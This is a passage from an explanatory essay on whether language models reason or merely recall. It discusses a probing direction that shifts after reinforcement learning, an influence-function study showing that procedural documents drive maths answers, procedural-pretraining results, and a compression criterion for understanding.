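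Nabi then examined a version of the model that someone else had trained further with reinforcement learning. A direction still separated the two groups perfectly, but it had turned by about 63° on average. An evaluator who kept using the original direction after more training could therefore be measuring the wrong thing. DiRL, a training method from 2026, keeps the direction fixed, though Nabi didn't test whether this does any harm.

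Nabi's labels are a bigger problem for the claim about mechanics, because they describe the questions and not how the model answered them. A maths problem that the model had memorised would still be labelled as reasoning. A better experiment would compare a model's internal states on problems from its training data with its states on equally hard new problems. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data might make this possible. Nabi also doesn't claim that the model uses this direction to produce its answers. Freiesleben similarly thinks that researchers in the wider field have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris, but nothing comparable for an ability as broad as reasoning.

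### Is recall the opposite of reasoning?

Some would say that separating retrieval from reasoning is a mistake, because human experts recall a great deal. A grandmaster recognises familiar arrangements of pieces, and a physicist sees at once that a problem is about conservation of energy, yet we still say that they understand chess and physics.

Models may work in a partly similar way. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents behind the answers of two models from the company Cohere. They used influence functions, which estimate how much more likely an answer would be if a document had counted slightly more in training. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions.

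The 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the maths questions, the answer appeared in these documents twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, and the influential documents showed the method instead. On questions about the slope of a line, documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or formulas, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others.

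Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures drawn from many documents rather than retrieving answers. They searched only a sample of the training data, so the most influential documents could have been missing. They think this unlikely, partly because some answers were in the sample and had little influence. They tested only easy maths and did not account for fine-tuning.

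Later experiments gave more direct evidence that procedures matter by changing the training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that particular kinds of procedural data improve particular skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn language, code and maths better if they first train on abstract procedures. Neither result shows how a finished commercial model answers a particular test question.

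These findings make the distinction between recall and reasoning less clear, but it still exists. A remembered method can solve problems that a remembered answer can't. In judging whether a model understands, it matters less whether the model recalled something than how many new problems it can solve with what it recalled.

Queloz and Beckmann offer a way to grade this. Let L(D) be the length of a full record of some data. Let L(M) be the length of a description of a model of the subject, and L(D|M) the length of whatever that model still leaves unexplained. The model has found a pattern if

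L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

A list of memorised answers is no shorter than the answers. Kepler's three laws condensed two decades of planetary records, and Newton's laws also covered comets and tides. But a stenographer could shorten the same records without learning anything about planets. Shortening shows understanding only when it uses patterns in the subject, not just patterns in how people write about it.

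A model that has learned the formula for dragging a backpack along a road has found a real but narrow pattern. If all 200 questions were of that kind, a score of 90% would be decent evidence that the model understands sliding friction. To say that it understands mechanics, an evaluator would also need to see it handle collisions, orbits, and cases where the familiar formula gives the wrong answer.
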